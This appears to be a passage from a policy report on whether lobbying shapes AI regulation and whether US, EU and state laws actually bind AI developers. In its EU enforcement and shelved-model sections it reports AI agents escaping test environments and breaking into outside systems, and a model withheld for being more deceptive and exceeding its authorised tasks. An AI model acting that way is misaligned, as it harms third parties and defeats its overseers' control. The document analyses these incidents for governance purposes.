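The total of 249 does not measure how much influence the industry had. An executive's remark that regulation stifles innovation counts as an instance regardless of whether it is true or any official believed it. A company that violates copyright law is breaking a rule, not persuading the government to change it. The choice of events also affects the total, since people argue about regulation at summits and during negotiations over a law. Few of the instances would meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

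Wei and colleagues' interviewees also mentioned agenda-setting more than any other channel, so two quite different methods suggest that the industry's arguments matter. But both methods are more likely to pick up influence that is easy to notice. Companies make their arguments in public to be heard, while private meetings appear in the news only if somebody talks about them.

Reporters can establish that a company made a payment, that a minister met its executives, or that a bill changed after they complained. Sometimes they can also obtain the emails. But they cannot observe what the minister would have decided without the company's involvement. The best substitute is to ask, for each policy, who else wanted the same result.

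### California's veto and New York's amendments

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it was too broad and could stifle innovation.

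Newsom had other reasons to hesitate. Prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. He complained that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their use was, a serious objection that some independent researchers shared. His veto message also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Even without lobbying, a governor might veto a bill to avoid driving those companies away. The AI super PACs cannot have been responsible, because the first large one did not exist until the following year. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, which Anthropic endorsed.

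New York's case is stronger evidence of industry influence. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed lawmakers to weaken it before she would sign. The changes relaxed the reporting requirements and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Leading the Future supported the final law but still spent $8.2 million opposing Bores, largely because he had pushed for the earlier version.

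The RAISE Act moved towards what the industry wanted at a stage that few voters follow. Hochul publicly justified the changes as bringing New York closer to California's law, so that companies would not face two different sets of rules. That is a benefit, but California's law was itself the milder successor to a bill that Newsom had vetoed. If industry pressure contributed to that veto, it also indirectly lowered the standard in New York. Hochul signed the act in December 2025, the same month that President Trump ordered federal action against burdensome state AI laws, which gave her another reason for caution.

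If this was capture, it was weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because New York still gained a law with duties and penalties where it had none before.

### Three attempts at preemption

A provision in Trump's 2025 budget bill would have banned states and cities from regulating AI for ten years. Several large technology companies lobbied for it, and the House passed the bill with the ban included. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

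The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican collapsed. But the industry clearly lost, and its opponents had less money. They included state attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). State politicians of both parties were defending their own powers, so nobody needed to pay them to campaign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also publicly opposed the ban.

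House Republicans tried to put similar language into the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states whose laws the administration considered too onerous. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so this was much less than the industry had sought from Congress.

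The industry had given Trump a great deal by then, starting with millions of dollars for his inauguration, and the Campaign Legal Center argues that the gifts brought clear returns. The order fits that argument, but it also fits Trump's public statements. In November he wrote that state overregulation threatened the economy and would let China catch up. His AI adviser, David Sacks, was a technology investor who held similar views. Trump may have adopted the industry's outlook without any particular donation changing his mind, which would be closer to cultural capture than to donors buying a policy.

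The third attempt was more of a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page draft bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026. For three years, the bill would override state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using them. In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

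In 2025 the industry's allies asked for ten years of preemption with no federal rules in exchange. A year later, the serious proposal offered three years and included binding duties. Election spending probably doesn't explain the change, since the Bores primary had not yet taken place. Opposition from the states and alarm about more capable models are more likely causes. Companies did keep preemption on the agenda after repeated defeats. Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be the "foundation of anything we do".

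The bill's opponents were spending money too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group that Carson also leads, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. CNBC reported in July that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the end of the year.

### Europe's delay

The EU has postponed many of the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The main deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2027. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. American technology companies and the Trump administration had also criticised the EU's digital rules.

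The delay also had practical causes. The bodies that write Europe's technical standards were late, so companies could not be sure how to comply. Several member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. Many European governments had also concluded, after a 2024 report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, that heavy regulation was one reason their economies were falling behind America's. Birhane and colleagues note that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025.

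Late standards can justify a postponement, but industry pressure may better explain why officials who had years to prepare let the standards run late, and why the EU delayed the duties instead of issuing temporary guidance. The postponement matters less for superintelligence than for job applicants, because it mainly concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and the Act has separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

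## Does existing law still bind AI developers?

Most of the laws that apply to an AI company are older than the company. Its lobbyists had no part in writing the rules on defective products, copyright or fraud, and courts can apply those rules before legislators understand AI. Developers have already paid large sums under them. But a company can treat these payments as a cost and carry on as before, so a change in what it does is better evidence that the law restrains it.

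### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders. She relied partly on product liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product. The defendants replied that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was speech.

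Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlement, no appeal court will decide in this case whether a chatbot is a product.

Character.AI had already changed the app in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Besides the lawsuits, the company faced a new California law on companion chatbots and a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry, but neither had required it to end those conversations.

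The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. It introduced parental controls about a month after the suit. Seven more suits against the company followed in November.

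### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest payment so far came from a copyright case. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission from the author, but building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, and the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

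Anthropic settled for so much because American copyright law sets damages per work. A jury can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the company faced theoretical maximum damages of about $72 billion. Its annual revenue was then running at around $5 billion. A fine capped at 3% of that would have been $150 million, a tenth of what it paid the authors.

The settlement changed Anthropic's conduct less than its size suggests. The company had to destroy the pirated files, but it had started buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. It did not have to withdraw any model, and it may keep training on books it buys. Copyright law has therefore affected how Anthropic gets its books much more than the models it builds with them.

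### The social media verdicts

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury decided that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms, and imposed $375 million in penalties. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing products that had harmed a young woman, and awarded her $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal.

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the Los Angeles case was about design features such as endless scrolling. A chatbot developer probably has less of that protection, because its own product writes the words.

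The New Mexico penalty equaled about 16 hours of Meta's 2025 revenue. The smaller Los Angeles award may matter more, because thousands of similar claims are pending. A thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion. New Mexico also asked the court to order changes to the platforms, including effective age checks, which would restrain Meta in a way the penalty alone does not.

Companies that lose in court can lobby to change the law under which they lost. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and presented this as damage control after the verdicts. But both verdicts came in the last week of March, so the companies must have spent nearly all of that money before they lost.

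### Consumer protection, privacy and hacking

Regulators with general powers can sometimes make a company change its service as well as fine it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. To regain access to the market, OpenAI added an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The authority also fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

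In the United States, the FTC has made companies delete models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum had to destroy face recognition software it had developed with users' pictures. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents. Such an investigation can lead to a lawsuit or end without action.

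A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, because one of the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The law was written with human hackers in mind and covers people who knowingly gain access to a computer without permission, so OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing. If that defence succeeds, the company may not be liable under this law when its agent does something that would be a crime for an employee.

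### What the European Commission can now do

The EU's AI Act covers any company that supplies a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

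These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only ask for cooperation. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos and turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that from August 2026 the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary.

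The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how they escalate. The office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code and help from outside experts. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

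The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is enough for a fine. Article 101 of the Act applies the same 3% maximum to such refusals, although Christoph puts it at 1%.

### The first four months of enforcement

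The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls this the first regulatory move under the Act. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later said that the requests to those developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

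This question became urgent in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. European Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*.

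OpenAI was much slower to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The AI Act may explain the difference, since Europe had reporting duties for companies and would soon be able to fine them, while Australia had no AI law of this kind. Two incidents are too few to be sure, and OpenAI may have had a contact in Brussels and none at Services Australia.

By October the AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, and it sent formal requests about the incidents. In November it followed up by asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December it was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations that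 could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

So far, the Act has obliged developers to answer questions. The Commission has not used these powers to fine anyone or order a model off the market. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they now contain their agents better, but it has not published their answers.

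A fine could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. The procedure for AI developers also lets them reply to preliminary findings and see the Commission's file, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The office can order safety measures without first imposing a fine, so it could move faster if it were confident of its evidence.

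It may struggle to get that evidence. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk reports that three safety organisations complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check.

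Enforcement could also provoke the American government. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, said in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) that the Trump administration might treat it as an attack on American business, as it had with earlier EU action against technology companies. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach the EU a few weeks later than other markets while companies finish their compliance work, and this modest delay may be the change Europeans notice most.

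### Does the Act apply before release?

The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both of the July incidents happened during testing, so Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act does not cover them. He said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as a company putting it into service. According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

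Scannell's reading fits the wording better. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for its intended purpose, and a developer whose system escapes has not supplied it or intended the escape. The comparison with a virus doesn't help the Commission much either, because the rules requiring laboratories to contain viruses apply before anything escapes.

The Commission has a better argument for models that also go on sale. Under the Act and its code of practice, the developer of such a model must manage the model's risks throughout its life, including during development. An escape in testing could be evidence that the developer had failed to do so. This argument would not work for a model that never goes on sale.

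Internal deployment raises a separate problem, because a company that uses a finished model for its own work is no longer just testing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, says it is an open question whether the Act applies to such models, but argues in detail that it often does. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union", and the Commission's guidelines give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of one placed on the market. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use an AI system, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there.

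The main exception is for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, so that it would cover a model that researchers made deceptive to study deception, but not one that helps a company develop its next product. On that reading, the Act could apply to AI that speeds up AI research, the internal use that worries people most. The boundary is unclear, however, because a company may later build a product on a discovery that began as pure science.

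The Act's preamble supports both sides. Recital 97 says the duties should not apply to a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

Even the broad reading requires some connection with Europe. If a developer ran a model in Texas, let only its Californian staff use it, and sent none of its output to Europe, none of Pistillo's arguments would clearly apply. Several would if its Dublin office also used the model. A developer with a secret superintelligence might therefore avoid the Act by barring its European employees from using the system.

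### California and New York

California's SB 53, the milder law that Newsom signed in 2025, avoids that dispute by naming internal use explicitly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its abilities and intended uses, with a summary of the risk assessment, according to the law firm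 O'Melveny.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet had to comply with it.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 5 days for a serious cyber breach, under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
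| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so even a hundred violations would cost it less than a day's revenue. The penalties can matter only if the company also fears the publicity, or the lawsuits that might follow an official finding.

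SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach probably met neither condition, so California officials could have learned of it from the news without OpenAI breaking the law.

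The framework is the most important part of SB 53 because a company that publishes one must follow it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failure to publish or update the framework among the possible violations. But the developer, not the state, decides how safe a model has to be, and can write a loose standard. Employers similarly set the standard in Edelman's account of civil rights law.

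An early dispute shows the difficulty. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for such models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. By early December, California had apparently not announced a penalty against any developer under the law.

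Most of the large developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the law has not obviously changed what they do. A developer that dropped its framework to keep up with a rival would now break the law, but it could still weaken the framework if it published the new version and its reasons for the change.

SB 53 may have its largest effect through employees. Staff who work on catastrophic risk can report dangers to the authorities and sue if the company retaliates. That would protect some of the people who now speak to journalists anonymously. The EU's AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers.

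### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government has shown it can hurt a leading AI developer, though it did not act to make AI safer. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems. The designation keeps Anthropic's products out of defence work, including work by other contractors.

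Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarises the results in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

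The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any developer that can update a model or block a dangerous use of it. If the government can treat that control as a threat, a developer that wants military contracts has a reason to give up some of its safeguards.

Anthropic went to court instead of dropping its limits, so the designation raised its costs without getting the government what it wanted. The case is still good evidence of state power, because an official decision cut a leading developer off from a major customer within weeks and an appeals court allowed it. A future government could threaten similar losses to force a developer to be more careful.

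But the Pentagon was asking for fewer limits on the use of AI, while Anthropic was asking for more. People who worry about governments misusing a superintelligence will find the California ruling more reassuring than the Pentagon's success, because the California court restrained the government.

### The White House Accord and a shelved model

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should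 check.

The Accord may well improve safety, since an auditor can find problems that a company has missed. But a company breaks no law by ignoring its commitments. The FTC could perhaps argue under the law on deception that breaking a public promise deceives consumers, as it has in privacy cases. It would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers.

The same month, OpenAI shelved a model for failing the company's own standards, a decision that is easier to mistake for legal restraint. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to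 do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI gave up something valuable, at least for some weeks, which is more than most of the lawsuits have achieved. But no American law required the model to pass an alignment test. OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could have decided differently if a rival had been further ahead. It also had commercial reasons for caution, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

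The law may have contributed indirectly. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own published framework, and the company was already facing investigations and a lawsuit over its agents. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much these pressures influenced the decision. The decision covered only the model's release, so OpenAI could have kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally. A competitor with looser standards could probably have released an equally deceptive model without breaking any American law.

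## Can one country's rules hold when AI can be built elsewhere?

American law would constrain a competitor in China even less. A state can pass laws about what people do abroad, but it cannot send its police there to enforce them. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this limit in a 1927 case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. American courts also assume that a statute covers only conduct inside the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise.

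### The race argument

Opponents of strict rules often argue that a country which restrains its own developers hands the lead to one that doesn't. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The argument depends on four claims:

- The rival would carry on if the country stopped.
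- The rival is close enough to overtake it.
- Arriving first brings a large and lasting advantage.
- Whoever arrives first can control what they have built.

China would probably carry on if America stopped its AI developers. The Chinese government is willing to hold up a release, and since 2023 it has required developers to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. But those rules mostly concern political content, and nothing suggests the government would stop its developers merely because America had.

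If America paused AI development, how soon China could overtake it would depend on the size of America's lead and how fast China moved during the pause. A six-month lead would last six months if China matched America's earlier pace, and a year if it moved at half that pace. China might well slow down, since it would have less to copy. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their models on millions of exchanges with Claude. Trump told the UN that America was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, America could pause briefly without losing its lead.

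Some evidence suggests that an early lead could grow. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A developer with a superintelligence might pull away from its rivals in the same way, or they might catch up within months.

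The claim about control matters most, because building a superintelligence first is worth nothing if its makers lose control of it. Suppose, for illustration, that losing control would do 100 units of harm to every country, that a rival which kept control would do 30 units of harm to a country that paused, and that each side has a 30% chance of losing control. A country that races and wins has an expected loss of 30. A country that pauses while its rival carries on does worse, with an expected loss of 51, because it faces the same 30 from a loss of control plus a 70% chance of losing 30 to a rival in control.

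But a pause might persuade the rival to stop too. If p is the chance that it does, and a joint halt costs nothing, pausing is better when

(1 − p) × 51 < 30,

which means when p is above about 41%. For someone who puts the chance of losing control at 10%, the threshold rises to 73%. For someone who puts it at 60%, it falls to 17%. So two people can agree entirely about China and still disagree about a pause, because they disagree about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

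Researchers have long disagreed about whether rival countries would cooperate. Gubrud argued in 1997 that advanced nanotechnology could make countries more self-reliant and so less inclined to cooperate, and that AGI could contribute to this. According to LessWrong, Shulman and Armstrong argued in 2009 that a technology as destabilising as advanced AI could make world leaders cooperate more than usual.

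### Markets, money and people

A state with a large market can influence companies beyond the reach of its police. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 because companies often follow EU standards worldwide. For example, Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide after the EU passed a law requiring that port in Europe.

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, the regulator must be competent, and its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, it must be impractical for companies to make one product for the strict market and another for everyone else.

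The last condition holds for only some AI rules. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer won't want to train a separate one for Europe, so a duty to assess risks during development could improve the model that everyone uses. But a developer can easily withdraw a model from one market and keep selling it in others, so if the European Commission ordered a dangerous model off the market, it could stay on sale in America. The threat of losing market access also has little influence over a company that doesn't need to sell its best system, and a developer with a superintelligence might earn more by using it than by renting it out.

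States can also go after people and assets. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, long claimed to have no headquarters. But it had American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty to violating American money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, flew in from the United Arab Emirates to plead guilty and later served four months in prison. Trump pardoned him in 2025. Moving abroad therefore doesn't protect a company that still wants American customers, banks or investors, although the government may lose interest in the case. A Chinese developer that needs none of these is much safer, especially because Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens.

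### Chips and data centres

AI hardware is easier to control than software because so few companies can make it. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can forbid a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer.

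These controls have probably hurt. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But the controls leak in several ways:

- Smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China.
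- Renting. A Chinese company can use restricted chips over the internet if they sit in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to extend export controls to this kind of remote access.
- Permission. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a far stronger chip than those the controls had allowed, if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

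Smuggling didn't force that last change, because the American government had the legal power to refuse the sales and allowed them for the money. This suggests that its willingness to restrict sales is at least as weak a point as its ability to enforce restrictions abroad.

Developers also need less hardware as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace held, a training run that needed 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. Chip controls are therefore most useful against the first superintelligence and less useful against later ones.

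Data centres are harder to hide than chips. Power companies know where the biggest ones are because they draw as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed an AI safety law. The bill would also limit exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, since companies could otherwise build the data centres abroad. Under the moratorium, developers could still train new models in the data centres they already have.

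Most of these tools lose force once a superintelligence exists:

| Tool | Before a superintelligence exists | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a market | Gives developers a reason to build more carefully | Can stop sales, but not internal use |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Can delay a rival by years | Too slow to matter |
| Controls on chips | Can slow or prevent training | Can limit extra copies, but cannot recover chips already abroad |
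| Closing data centres | Can stop a training run | Works only if the state can find and enter every building with a copy |
| Arrests, fines and frozen assets | Can deter executives, staff and investors | Can still punish them, but cannot stop the system |

### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights (its trained parameters), no court can get them back. Users can keep copies anywhere, and people with modest skills can retrain a copy to ignore its safeguards. A regulator can prevent publication only if the developer is within its jurisdiction.

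The best open-weight models are Chinese. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the strongest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If the United States banned the publication of weights, American companies would stop releasing them, but Chinese developers would continue to release the best open-weight models.

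The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests, but in October it put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the gap shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. All these figures leave out the stronger models that American developers have not released.

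If an American company built a superintelligence and the gap stayed this small, a downloadable equivalent could follow within about a year. The Chinese government might prevent that by forbidding its companies to give away anything so powerful, but an American regulator has no say in that decision.

Running a large open-weight model still takes expensive servers, so a government can monitor the cloud companies that rent them out. It would find it much harder to locate a single copy in a private building. American policy is also working against such control. A bill before Congress would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill might reduce American dependence on China, but it would also increase the number of models that can't be recalled once released.

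### The proposed American ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Sanders and Casar is a good test of how far a national law could reach, because it is about as strict as such a law could be. Besides superintelligence itself, it would ban any AI system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason counts six such traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

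Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. This would avoid the EU AI Act's gap for internal use. Banning funding would stop American investors from paying for the same work abroad. Developers of advanced AI that remained legal would have to submit plans before starting and obtain federal approval before release.

The bill might cover AI already in use, and not only because it defines superintelligence broadly. Its sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which, as Reason points out, matches one of the forbidden traits. The criminal penalties would also apply to reckless violations. In law, recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk, so a company could not escape liability simply by declining to test its model. Since developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, a ban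 that covered only deliberate violations would be much weaker.

The law would at first reach the companies that matter most, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models and all three are American. US prosecutors could charge their executives, and US courts could close their data centres. A company that wanted to leave would need a host country with enough chips and electricity, and many of its staff might refuse to move. Some employees support the ban. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games.

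The ban on possession could also apply to an American business that downloaded a Chinese model with a forbidden trait. Police could enforce it against large companies, but much less easily against individuals. The Chinese developer could still build the next model. Sanders and Casar explain that the bill deals with foreign developers mainly through export controls and by making international agreements against superintelligence a goal of American policy. Export controls would at best slow those developers, and agreements depend on other governments, which Congress cannot control.

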